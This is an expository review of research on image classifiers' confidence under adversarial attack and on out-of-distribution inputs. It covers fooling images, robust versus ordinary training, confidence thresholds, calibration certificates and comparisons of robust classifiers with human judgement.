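A classifier can also be highly confident about an image because the image is unlike anything in the training set. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLUs, the neurons that output max(0, a). Each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on/off patterns therefore divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and each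 logit follows a single such formula within a region.

Multiplying a picture by a growing factor α moves the input outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line can't return to one it has left, so beyond some value of α it must stay in a single region. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the leading class and the others grows without limit, except in rare cases where two classes have the same rate.

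Suppose the three logits are 0.3α, 0.2α and 0.1α. The confidence is 37% at α = 1, 67% at α = 10 and over 99.99% at α = 100. Temperature scaling with T = 10 doesn't prevent this, because the confidence still reaches 99.99% at α = 1,000. Networks that score inputs by their distance from training examples avoid the problem, because far from all the examples every score approaches zero and the classes become equally probable. Hein and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover vision transformers, whose layers aren't piecewise linear.

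Real images have a limited range of colour values, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. To test whether the effect still appears, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the colour values back into the valid range. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST classifier and between 8.1 and 28.1 for classifiers trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After clipping, the classifiers were still over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the colour values to the maximum, so a typical image is mostly white with coloured specks.

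### Fooling images

An attacker can also search for meaningless images that a classifier labels with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, did this with an evolutionary algorithm that stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. The algorithm repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random, and runs the classifier on the result. If the new image gets higher confidence for any class than that class's stored image, the new image replaces the stored one.

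"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" uses two methods to evolve images that classifiers label with high confidence. One changes colour values independently, which produces something like television static. The other evolves a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. Both methods produced unrecognisable images that LeNet, trained on MNIST, classified with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds of evolution, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, though 45 classes had images above 99%. With regular patterns, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. Following the gradient from a nearly blank image also produced mostly unrecognisable images classified with 99.99% confidence.

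The patterns often contained a few features of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". A classifier only has to tell the classes apart, so one distinctive feature may be enough, even if the rest of the object is missing. When Nguyen and colleagues removed repeated copies of a feature, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly, which suggests the copies had added to the evidence for the class.

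These images show that a classifier's high confidence doesn't mean an image resembles the training pictures. Like television static, they have no true label, and they aren't adversarial examples. The effect partly transferred between networks, with AlexNet giving the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet.

Nguyen and colleagues then added a "fooling images" class and retrained the classifiers. On ImageNet, median confidence on newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, partly because the retrained network had learned to recognise the patterns' style. It put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of generator into the new class. On MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining didn't help.

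Hein and colleagues got better results on small images by adding a search to the training. Half of each training batch was noise images. PGD searched within 0.3 per colour value of each one for the image with the highest confidence, and training then lowered the classifier's confidence on that image. They tested this with a longer search of 200 steps. Ordinary classifiers averaged 100% confidence on the resulting images, and classifiers trained on noise without a search still averaged 94.6% or more on three of the four datasets. Classifiers trained with the search averaged 16.2% on MNIST and close to the lowest possible value on the other three datasets, and their test error on ordinary pictures hardly changed. However, the test started from the same kind of noise as the training, so it doesn't establish that regular patterns would also fail to produce high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues'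 percentages come from networks that are now very old, so they don't indicate how easily current classifiers are fooled.

### Shortcut cues in real photographs

Natural adversarial examples need a different explanation, because they are real photographs of familiar objects. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidates for ImageNet-A and found several recurring causes of error. Some errors came from the background or from objects that often appear together, as when classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys. These cues are shortcuts that work on most training photographs but aren't part of the object itself. Other errors came from stretching a visual concept too far, such as confusing tricycles with bicycles or digital clocks with keyboards. Colour also mattered, and a classifier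 that confidently labelled one image "banana" gave the correct label after the image's colour was changed.

These explanations are based on inspecting examples, some with heatmaps. Showing that snow causes the label "shovel" would require removing the snow and classifying the picture again.

Classifiers usually have at least 90% accuracy on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, a newly trained ResNet-50 had 2.2% accuracy, partly because the photographs were selected using ResNet-50 classifiers. Accuracy was also low for designs not used in the selection, at 28.2% for DeiT-base, a vision transformer, and 6.1% for ResNet-152, a convolutional network. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on about ten times as much data raised its accuracy to 11.4%, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had only 1.7%.

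Newer classifiers do much better on ImageNet-A. Of the 962 classifiers covered in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), 801 get less than 30% of it right, but accuracy rises rapidly once a classifier's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures passes 80%. The photographs in ImageNet-A were hard for classifiers around 2019, and many are no longer hard for the best ones.

ImageNet-A's filter required low confidence in the correct class, but not high confidence in a wrong one. A companion collection, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, which include triceratops but not Tyrannosaurus rex, for example. Each picture was selected because a ResNet-50 had placed it in one of those classes with high confidence.

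A good classifier should be less confident about such pictures than about familiar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how well low confidence identifies them, on a scale where guessing scores about 16.7% and perfect detection scores 100%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, as expected given how the pictures were selected, but ResNet-152 reached only 18.0% and DeiT-base 24.8%.

### How the attack's objective affects confidence

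A classifier's confidence in a deliberately caused error depends on the attacker's goal. In the two-class linear example, the photograph had a logit of −2 for the wrong class, and each 1/255 of change per colour value raised it by about 1.2. A smallest-change attack stops just after the logit passes zero, at a change of about 1.7/255, where the classifier has slightly over 50% confidence in the wrong class. An attack that maximises the loss uses the whole allowance, which raises that confidence to 94% with an allowance of 4/255 and to over 99.9% with 8/255.

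An attack that looks for the smallest change only has to give a wrong class the highest probability, which can be below 50% when there are many classes. Attacks that raise the loss on the correct label don't have to move all the probability to one wrong class either, but in practice they often move most of it there. Hein and colleagues applied PGD to test pictures for their four ordinary classifiers, and the average confidence was at least 99.9% on every dataset. On unmodified CIFAR-100 pictures, it was only 75.1%. Anyone who relied on confidence would therefore have trusted the classifier more on the attacked pictures than on the originals.

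### Robust and ordinary classifiers compared

Adversarial training changes this pattern. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. It recorded each classifier's labels and confidences on unmodified pictures, under PGD, and under Square Attack, the random search that is also part of AutoAttack.

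On both CIFAR datasets, ordinary classifiers tended to be highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Under PGD attacks, they were on average more confident when wrong than when right. Robust classifiers were less confident in general, and they were usually less confident when wrong than when right, even under PGD attacks.

One can measure the separation with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means that confidence separates the two perfectly, 0.5 that it contains no useful information, and a value below 0.5 that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence. Grabinski and colleagues give these values for six CIFAR-10 classifiers:

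| Design | Training | No attack | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Same, new downsampling | Adversarial | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Same, learnable activations | Adversarial | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

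When the AUC is 0.09, accepting only the most confident answers would mostly select errors. Robust classifiers have an AUC of at least 0.96 under both attacks, though ordinarily trained classifiers do slightly better on unmodified pictures. A new downsampling method reduces the false patterns that can appear when a network shrinks its internal image, and learnable activations replace ReLUs. Both changes improve the AUC slightly, but Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that they had few such classifiers to examine.

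A robust classifier's confidence distinguishes its correct predictions from its errors better when it is under attack than when it is not. This is probably because a bounded attack succeeds first on pictures close to a class boundary. For a robust classifier, those errors stay near the boundary and have low confidence, while the pictures it still classifies correctly are the ones it was already confident about.

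Some of the robust classifiers had extra training data and none of the ordinary ones did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Grabinski and colleagues also report average calibration errors on unmodified pictures of 0.67 for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.19 for robust ones. The 0.67 can't be on the same scale as Guo and colleagues' measure, because a classifier that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most five percentage points on average, so the AUC values are easier to interpret.

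#### Do robust classifiers overfit the attack?

Grabinski and colleagues warn that robust classifiers seem to overfit to the kind of attack used in their training. Most adversarial training uses PGD or a close relative, and robust classifiers' large advantage is against these attacks. Under Square Attack, which neither robust nor ordinary classifiers had been trained on, confidence identified errors about equally well for both groups on average. On the CIFAR datasets, ordinary classifiers could even classify more of the attacked pictures correctly than robust ones.

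But the two attacks also stop at different points. Square Attack stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the picture near the boundary, where even an ordinary classifier has low confidence. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes. Ordinary classifiers may therefore do well under Square Attack because of where it stops, not because robust classifiers were not trained on it. A random search that continued after the label changed would help separate the two explanations.

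The surprisingly high accuracy of ordinary CIFAR classifiers may also mean that the random search was weak. On ImageNet, Square Attack reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 11.5%, while the five robust classifiers kept between 42.3% and 61.3%. Confidence followed the same general pattern on ImageNet as on CIFAR, but five robust classifiers are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Rejecting uncertain answers

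If wrong answers had low confidence, a service could send pictures below some confidence threshold to a person instead of answering. Hein and colleagues tested a threshold that accepted 95% of unmodified test pictures. The table gives the percentage of PGD pictures that also passed. The perturbation bound was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1, or about 25/255, for the other datasets.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
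|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With noise images | 95.3 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With searched noise images | 78.2 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 97.5 |

The threshold is useless for ordinary classifiers. Training on the searched noise images helps considerably on SVHN and somewhat on CIFAR-10, even though it includes no attacked photographs. Hein and colleagues call this improvement partly unexpected. After this training, more than a quarter of the attacked SVHN pictures still pass the threshold, as do nearly all of the CIFAR-100 ones.

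Ordinary adversarial training teaches a classifier to label attacked pictures correctly. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele instead train it to give every class the same probability on these pictures, such as 10% for each of ten classes, while keeping full confidence in the correct label for unmodified pictures. The classifier can then mislabel an attacked picture without doing harm, provided that a confidence threshold rejects the picture. They aim for the low confidence to extend to attacks that weren't used in training.

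An attacker who knows about the threshold has to produce a wrong label with enough confidence to pass it. In the linear example, a threshold of 80% raises the required change from 1.7/255 to 2.9/255, which is still within a bound of 4/255. A threshold of 95% would stop the attack at that bound, but it would also reject the original photograph, which the classifier labels with 88% confidence. Rejection therefore makes attacks harder but also excludes some ordinary pictures.

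With a neural network, the attacker can maximise the probability of the most likely wrong class or use the Carlini–Wagner attack with a large κ, which requires the wrong class to lead the others by a wide margin. A smallest-change attack would be a poor test of a rejection rule, because it stops where confidence is low. PGD on the usual loss can also mislead if it gets stuck at a picture with nearly equal probabilities while a confident error exists elsewhere within the bound. Hein and colleagues' search from noise images tests the rule directly by maximising confidence. It passed the threshold every time against ordinary classifiers and at most 4.2% of the time against classifiers trained on noise images found by such a search.

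Detection methods have often failed against attackers who know about them. Hein and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such methods. Grabinski and colleagues' results are encouraging for robust classifiers, but neither of their attacks was designed to pass a confidence threshold. Their high AUC values show that confidence can identify errors from these two attacks, but don't show whether it would work against an attacker who aims for confident errors.

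### Certificates for calibration

The certificates described earlier concern a classifier's label and give no limit on how far its confidence can move. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to bound calibration under attack instead. They sort pictures into bins by confidence, as for the expected calibration error, and leave out pictures close to the edge of a bin. For those that remain, they claim that no change of ℓ2 length up to R can make the gap between accuracy and average confidence larger than

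gap without attack + √(ln(2/α) / 2m) + L·R.

Here m is the number of pictures in the bin, α is the accepted chance of error, and L is the steepest rate at which any picture's confidence changes. The middle term allows for the limited number of pictures. For a bin of 200 pictures with a gap of 0.05, α = 0.05, L = 0.5 and R = 0.1, the three terms are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, so accuracy and confidence should differ by at most 0.20.

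Fillioux and colleagues tested this on 11 medical image datasets, mainly with vision transformers, which they chose partly for their good calibration. On the eight datasets where the test pictures resembled those used to compute the bound, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins, two to three times the share for the methods they compared it with. With a ResNet-18 it held in at least 95% of bins, but on the three datasets where the two sets of pictures differed, the share fell to between 23% and 57%.

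A true certificate would hold in every bin, apart from the small chance of error that α allows. One weakness is that Fillioux and colleagues estimate L from the gradient at each unmodified picture. A proof would need the steepest slope anywhere in the allowed region, as with the certificates for labels.

The middle term is another weakness, because it covers chance variation between samples, while an attacker turns right answers into wrong ones deliberately. A correct value of L would rule out such changes only in bins well above 50% confidence, because the predicted class can't change without the confidence falling to 50% or less.

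The bounds are also loose. For the two smaller transformers, they differed from the measured gap by an average of between 0.32 and 0.50, which is too much for a doctor deciding whether to trust an answer given with 90% confidence. The permitted change is very small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 length of 0.1 corresponds to changing a single greyscale pixel by a tenth of its range. Fillioux and colleagues call the work exploratory and point out that a classifier can remain well calibrated while misclassifying attacked pictures.

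### Confidence in an outdated label

A classifier can also err by keeping the same answer after an edit changes what people see in an image. Tramèr and colleagues call such images invariance adversarial examples and show that defences against ordinary adversarial examples can make this error more common.

The min-max objective helps explain why. If the allowed region around a training picture includes pictures that people would label differently, training pushes the classifier towards high confidence in the wrong label for those pictures. If training succeeds, a confidence threshold can't reject them. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training would instead train the classifier to have low confidence on them, which is safer but still doesn't produce the correct label.

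Tramèr and colleagues trace excessive invariance to features that predict the labels in a standard dataset and are too robust. Suppose every cow in a training set stands on green pasture and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses only the background labels all the training pictures correctly, and small changes to the animal don't affect its output. If someone replaces the cow with a camel and leaves the pasture, the classifier still labels the picture "cow" with the same confidence. Bounded attacks on the training pictures wouldn't reveal the problem, because replacing a whole background takes a much larger change than they allow.

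## Testing robust classifiers against human judgement

Adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only close to its training pictures. Replacing the cow in a training picture with a camel produces an image far outside that region, as does generating a new image from scratch. A robust classifier might still separate the classes there as people do. Researchers can test this by finding images on which two robust classifiers disagree and asking people what they see.

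*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) introduced images that two classifiers label differently, to compare neural networks as models of human vision. A search for adversarial examples needs a stand-in for human judgement, such as a distance bound or a requested class, but a search for a controversial stimulus needs only the two classifiers. If one labels a single digit "7" and the other labels it "3", at least one is wrong, and people have to judge the image only once, after the search.

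### The first tests, on digits and small photographs

Golan and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise a score. For classifiers A and B and the digits 7 and 3, the score is the smallest of four numbers:

A's probability for 7, 1 − A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, 1 − B's probability for 7.

The classifiers gave each digit its own probability instead of using softmax, so each could detect both a 7 and a 3 in an image, or neither. If A gives 0.9 for 7 and 0.2 for 3, while B gives 0.6 for 3 and 0.1 for 7, the score is 0.6, which is B's probability for 3. The search then has to make B more confident that the image shows a 3, because raising A's confidence in the 7 would not raise the score.

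When both classifiers were ordinary networks, the images usually looked meaningless to people, like fooling images. When one was adversarially trained with an ℓ2 bound, the images showed traces of digits, and people tended to see the digit that this classifier predicted.

Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. A classifier containing a generative model of each digit predicted their ratings best. The ℓ2-trained network came fourth of nine, significantly ahead of the other networks that only learn to tell digits apart, including one trained with an ℓ∞ bound. On CIFAR-10, a network trained both to classify images and to model their distribution came first, followed by two adversarially trained networks. No classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

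These results suggest that adversarial training brings a classifier's answers closer to people's, at least on small images. But Reznik and colleagues note that when both classifiers are robust, searching in pixel space often produces unrecognisable images. Such images reveal errors but don't show where a classifier separates one class from another.

### A search through BigGAN

Reznik and colleagues therefore searched the inputs of BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. They used the same four robust classifiers as in their AutoAttack tests, two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L).

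BigGAN normally turns a latent vector of 128 numbers and one class label into an image. Here it received a blend of two classes, A and B, so the search adjusted 130 numbers, made up of the latent vector and a score for each class. To set the blend, the program divided the two scores by 3 and applied softmax. Equal scores gave an even blend, and a lead of 3 gave 73% of the higher-scoring class and 27% of the other. The program also shrank any latent vector longer than 11.5, which is just above the typical length of the random vectors used to train BigGAN.

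The search minimises

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x),

where f₁ and f₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities for image x. If both targets have a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.2, it is 1.62, so convincing only one classifier isn't enough.

Song and colleagues' GAN search follows the victim's gradient. Reznik and colleagues instead used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that only compares losses:

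1. Draw 22 candidate vectors from a normal distribution over the 130 numbers.
2. Generate an image from each and compute its loss.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates, and reshape it to sample more widely in directions that have helped.
4. Repeat until a stopping rule applies, for at most 500 rounds, and keep the image at the distribution's centre.

The search may need to test up to 11,000 images in one run, but masked gradients don't affect it, and it works even when a classifier returns only probabilities.

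The eight classes were four animals (lion, golden retriever, indigo bird and tailed frog) and four vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). They give 56 ways to assign different targets to two classifiers. With six pairs of classifiers and three images for each assignment, the final set had 1,008 images. Reznik and colleagues ran the search at least eight times per combination, scored each image by the lower of its two target probabilities, and kept the images with the highest scores.

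An image only had to make each classifier rate its own target class as more likely than the other classifier's target. For the most controversial images, each classifier gave its own target, on average, 99% of the probability it assigned to the two classes combined. A classifier that gave 10% to "lion" and 0.1% to "race car" would also reach 99%, even if it gave a third class a higher probability. The loss rewards high confidence across all 1,000 classes, but the 99% figure doesn't show that every image achieved it.

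### Why the classifiers average 50%

Sixty online participants each judged 168 images, with no time limit. They chose between the two target classes and marked each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. Each image received judgements from ten participants.

The table covers the 504 images designed to make pairs of classifiers disagree. The last column gives a score that also accounts for confidence, where 1 is perfect correspondence and 0 is none.

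| Classifier | Matches people's choices | 95% interval | Score with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 47.3–55.3% | 0.10 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 46.7–54.8% | 0.15 |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 45.3–53.3% | 0.07 |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 44.5–52.4% | 0.02 |

The majority vote of the other nine participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The classifiers' average had to be 50%, so it isn't evidence that they were guessing. On every image the two classifiers gave opposite answers and people had to pick one of them, so each choice matched exactly one classifier. Four far better classifiers would also average 50%, as long as the search could still find images on which they disagreed. The same would be true of two people if a program could find images on which they disagreed. Reznik and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that each brain may have its own adversarial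 weaknesses, which are hard to find because such a search is hard to run on a person.

The design allowed individual classifiers to score far from 50%. If people had always sided with ResNet-101, it would have scored 100% and the other three would have averaged 33%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the classifiers, with a realistic amount of disagreement, that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four classifiers separates these classes as people do, and none is much closer to people than the others. It doesn't measure how often any of them errs on ordinary photographs.

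Ambiguous images don't explain why the classifiers agreed with people only about half the time. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, the classifiers' agreement with them ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%. When people were certain of their choices, it ranged from 48.0% to 52.6%, while the majority choice of the other participants matched those choices at least 92.6% of the time. The same arithmetic keeps the classifiers' average near 50% in these subsets too, but a classifier that matched people on the clear images would have scored well above that.

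The score with confidence depends on the strength of preferences as well as the number of matching choices. Suppose a classifier agrees with a person on one image and disagrees on another, and the person is equally confident about both. If the classifier prefers its choice more strongly on the image where they agree, the score is 0.3, even though only half the choices match. The scores for the two convolutional networks are significantly above zero, so their stronger preferences matched people's choices somewhat more often. The differences between the four classifiers' scores are not significant.

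### Classifiers that played no part in the search

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench on all 1,008 images, leaving out close relatives of the four. These classifiers had no built-in average of 50%. They matched individual participants' choices 67.3% of the time on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

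That 81.3% is a fairer standard than the roughly 86% for majority votes, because a vote averages out individual differences. If nine of ten people answer "lion", a person's answer matches the majority of the others 90% of the time, but two people picked at random agree only 80% of the time. Measured against the 81.3%, the outside classifiers were a little over halfway from guessing to human agreement.

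Each of the original four classifiers did about as well on images made with the other three, scoring 64.6% to 72.0%. Much of the mismatch was therefore specific to the classifiers under attack, as with the GAN images that transferred poorly between MNIST classifiers. Some of it was not, however, because the outside classifiers still matched people less well than people matched each other.

The remaining gap of 14 percentage points probably overstates the difference on ordinary images. The search selected images on which at least one robust classifier disagrees with any given person, but it didn't select images on which people disagree with each other. Similar classifiers are likely to share some of the errors on the selected images.

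The outside classifiers don't seem to share one alternative way of classifying the images either, because two of them agreed only 67.2% of the time. If each matched the human majority on about 73% of images, which roughly fits the results, and their errors were independent, two classifiers would agree about 60% of the time. The higher actual figure suggests that they share some errors but far from all.

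### What a choice between two labels can hide

In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, people could not answer "neither" or "both", so one classifier got credit for a match even if the image looked like neither class. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte points out that two disagreeing models can both be wrong, as when one labels an image a 3, the other labels it a 7, and people see nothing. Golan and colleagues' ratings could record that outcome.

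Giving people few labels to choose from can also make them seem to recognise more than they do. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could pick the label a classifier had given to apparently meaningless images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data. In two experiments with fooling images and two labels, people picked the classifier's label 74% and 62% of the time. With 48 labels, they picked it about 10% of the time, where guessing would give 2%.

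Dujmović and colleagues then tested people on ten of the images, with four labels to choose from for each. One image was a fluorescent orange curve that a network confidently labelled "volcano". People agreed with the network on 49.8% of images when the other three labels were chosen at random, but on only 28.5% when those labels also fitted the image, as "lighter" and "table lamp" did for the curve. Guessing would give 25%, so people had mostly been using broad cues such as colour to rule out labels.

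The same could happen with the BigGAN images. Of the 28 pairs of classes, 16 combine an animal with a vehicle, and a patch of fur may be enough to choose "lion" over "container ship". A person who is certain may only be certain that the image looks more like a lion than a ship. The high agreement between people is therefore weaker evidence that they recognised an object. But the classifiers were compared on the same two labels, and they still disagreed with people about which one fitted better.

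Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, used a freer test. They searched 168,000 Flickr photographs for those on which two ImageNet classifiers gave very different labels, each with at least 80% confidence. People then answered a separate yes-or-no question about each label, so they could reject both, or accept both if the photograph showed two objects, such as guacamole in a mortar. Real photographs avoid the artificial look of generated images, but a search can only find errors on photographs in the collection.

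Every BigGAN image contained something like an object, but some were hard to describe. They were blends of two classes, enlarged from 128 by 128 pixels. Also testing unmodified BigGAN images would have shown how much of the mismatch comes from the generator and how much from the search. The test used only eight classes, so the results may not hold for finer distinctions, such as those between dog breeds.

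Reznik and colleagues name further limits. All the classifiers came from work on resisting ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, so classifiers with other kinds of robustness might give different results. The classifiers also differed in training methods and data, and there was only one trained copy of each, so differences in their results can't be attributed to their designs. The experiment included no ordinarily trained classifiers, so it shows that adversarial training isn't sufficient for human-like classification, but not whether it helps.

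### Changes that people see too

There is good evidence that attacks on robust classifiers affect human judgement more than attacks on ordinary ones. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used PGD on versions of ResNet-50 to alter photographs, then showed them to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. When the changes were made with a robust ResNet-50 and had an ℓ2 length of up to 30, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. In targeted attacks, they chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same length made with an ordinary ResNet-50 had little effect on people's choices.

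These changes are much larger than the usual bounded attacks allow. A change of length 30, spread evenly, alters every colour value by about 20 of the 255 steps. It is five times as long as the longest change allowed by a bound of 4/255, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. If people also see the new category, the image is no longer an adversarial example. To shift people's answers as often as a second robust network's, the changes had to be about twice as large.

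Gaziv and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Reznik and colleagues. If PGD keeps adding what a robust classifier treats as evidence for "dog", people often end up seeing a dog. But people and the classifier may still change their answers at different points or weigh conflicting evidence differently, and the BigGAN search looks for images with conflicting evidence.

The type of adversarial training may matter too. Gaziv and colleagues mainly used networks trained with ℓ2 bounds and found that networks trained with ℓ∞ bounds were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen category. The four classifiers in the BigGAN experiment were all trained with ℓ∞ bounds. Repeating that experiment with ℓ2-trained classifiers would test whether the type of training explains part of the mismatch.

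Images made with a diffusion model hint that robust classifiers, like people, rely on shape. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) adjusted the starting noise and text input of Stable Diffusion to maximise one classifier's probability for a class minus another's. When they favoured a robust vision transformer over an ordinary one, objects kept their shapes but gained smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The robust classifier became more confident in the class, while the ordinary one's confidence fell to zero. This fits earlier findings that robust classifiers rely more on shape than ordinary ones do. However, the evidence consists of selected examples, and the search didn't look for images that only the ordinary classifier gets right.

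### What robust classifiers still ignore

Another test is whether a network is insensitive to differences that people notice, the kind of failure that Tramèr and colleagues found with edited digits. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise and adjusted it until one of a network's layers responded almost exactly as it did to a real photograph. They call the result a model metamer. If the network is insensitive only to differences that people also miss, people should recognise the same object in the metamer as in the photograph.

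For ordinary networks, metamers made from late layers often looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 categories scored close to chance. Adversarial training made the metamers significantly easier to recognise, while training on random changes of the same size didn't have the same benefit. People still recognised late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks less reliably than photographs, and Feather and colleagues note that offering only 16 categories inflates the scores. Training networks to rely more on shape didn't help, so a preference for shape isn't enough to make a network's perception match people's.

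Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people, so much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. This fits the BigGAN result that classifiers matched human judgements better on images made with other classifiers.

Neither study found a reliable link between a network's robustness and how closely it matched people. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found a statistically insignificant correlation of 0.31 between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy under PGD and agreement with people among their 17 outside classifiers. But with so few classifiers, a correlation would have to reach about 0.49 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests, so they could have missed a moderate link.
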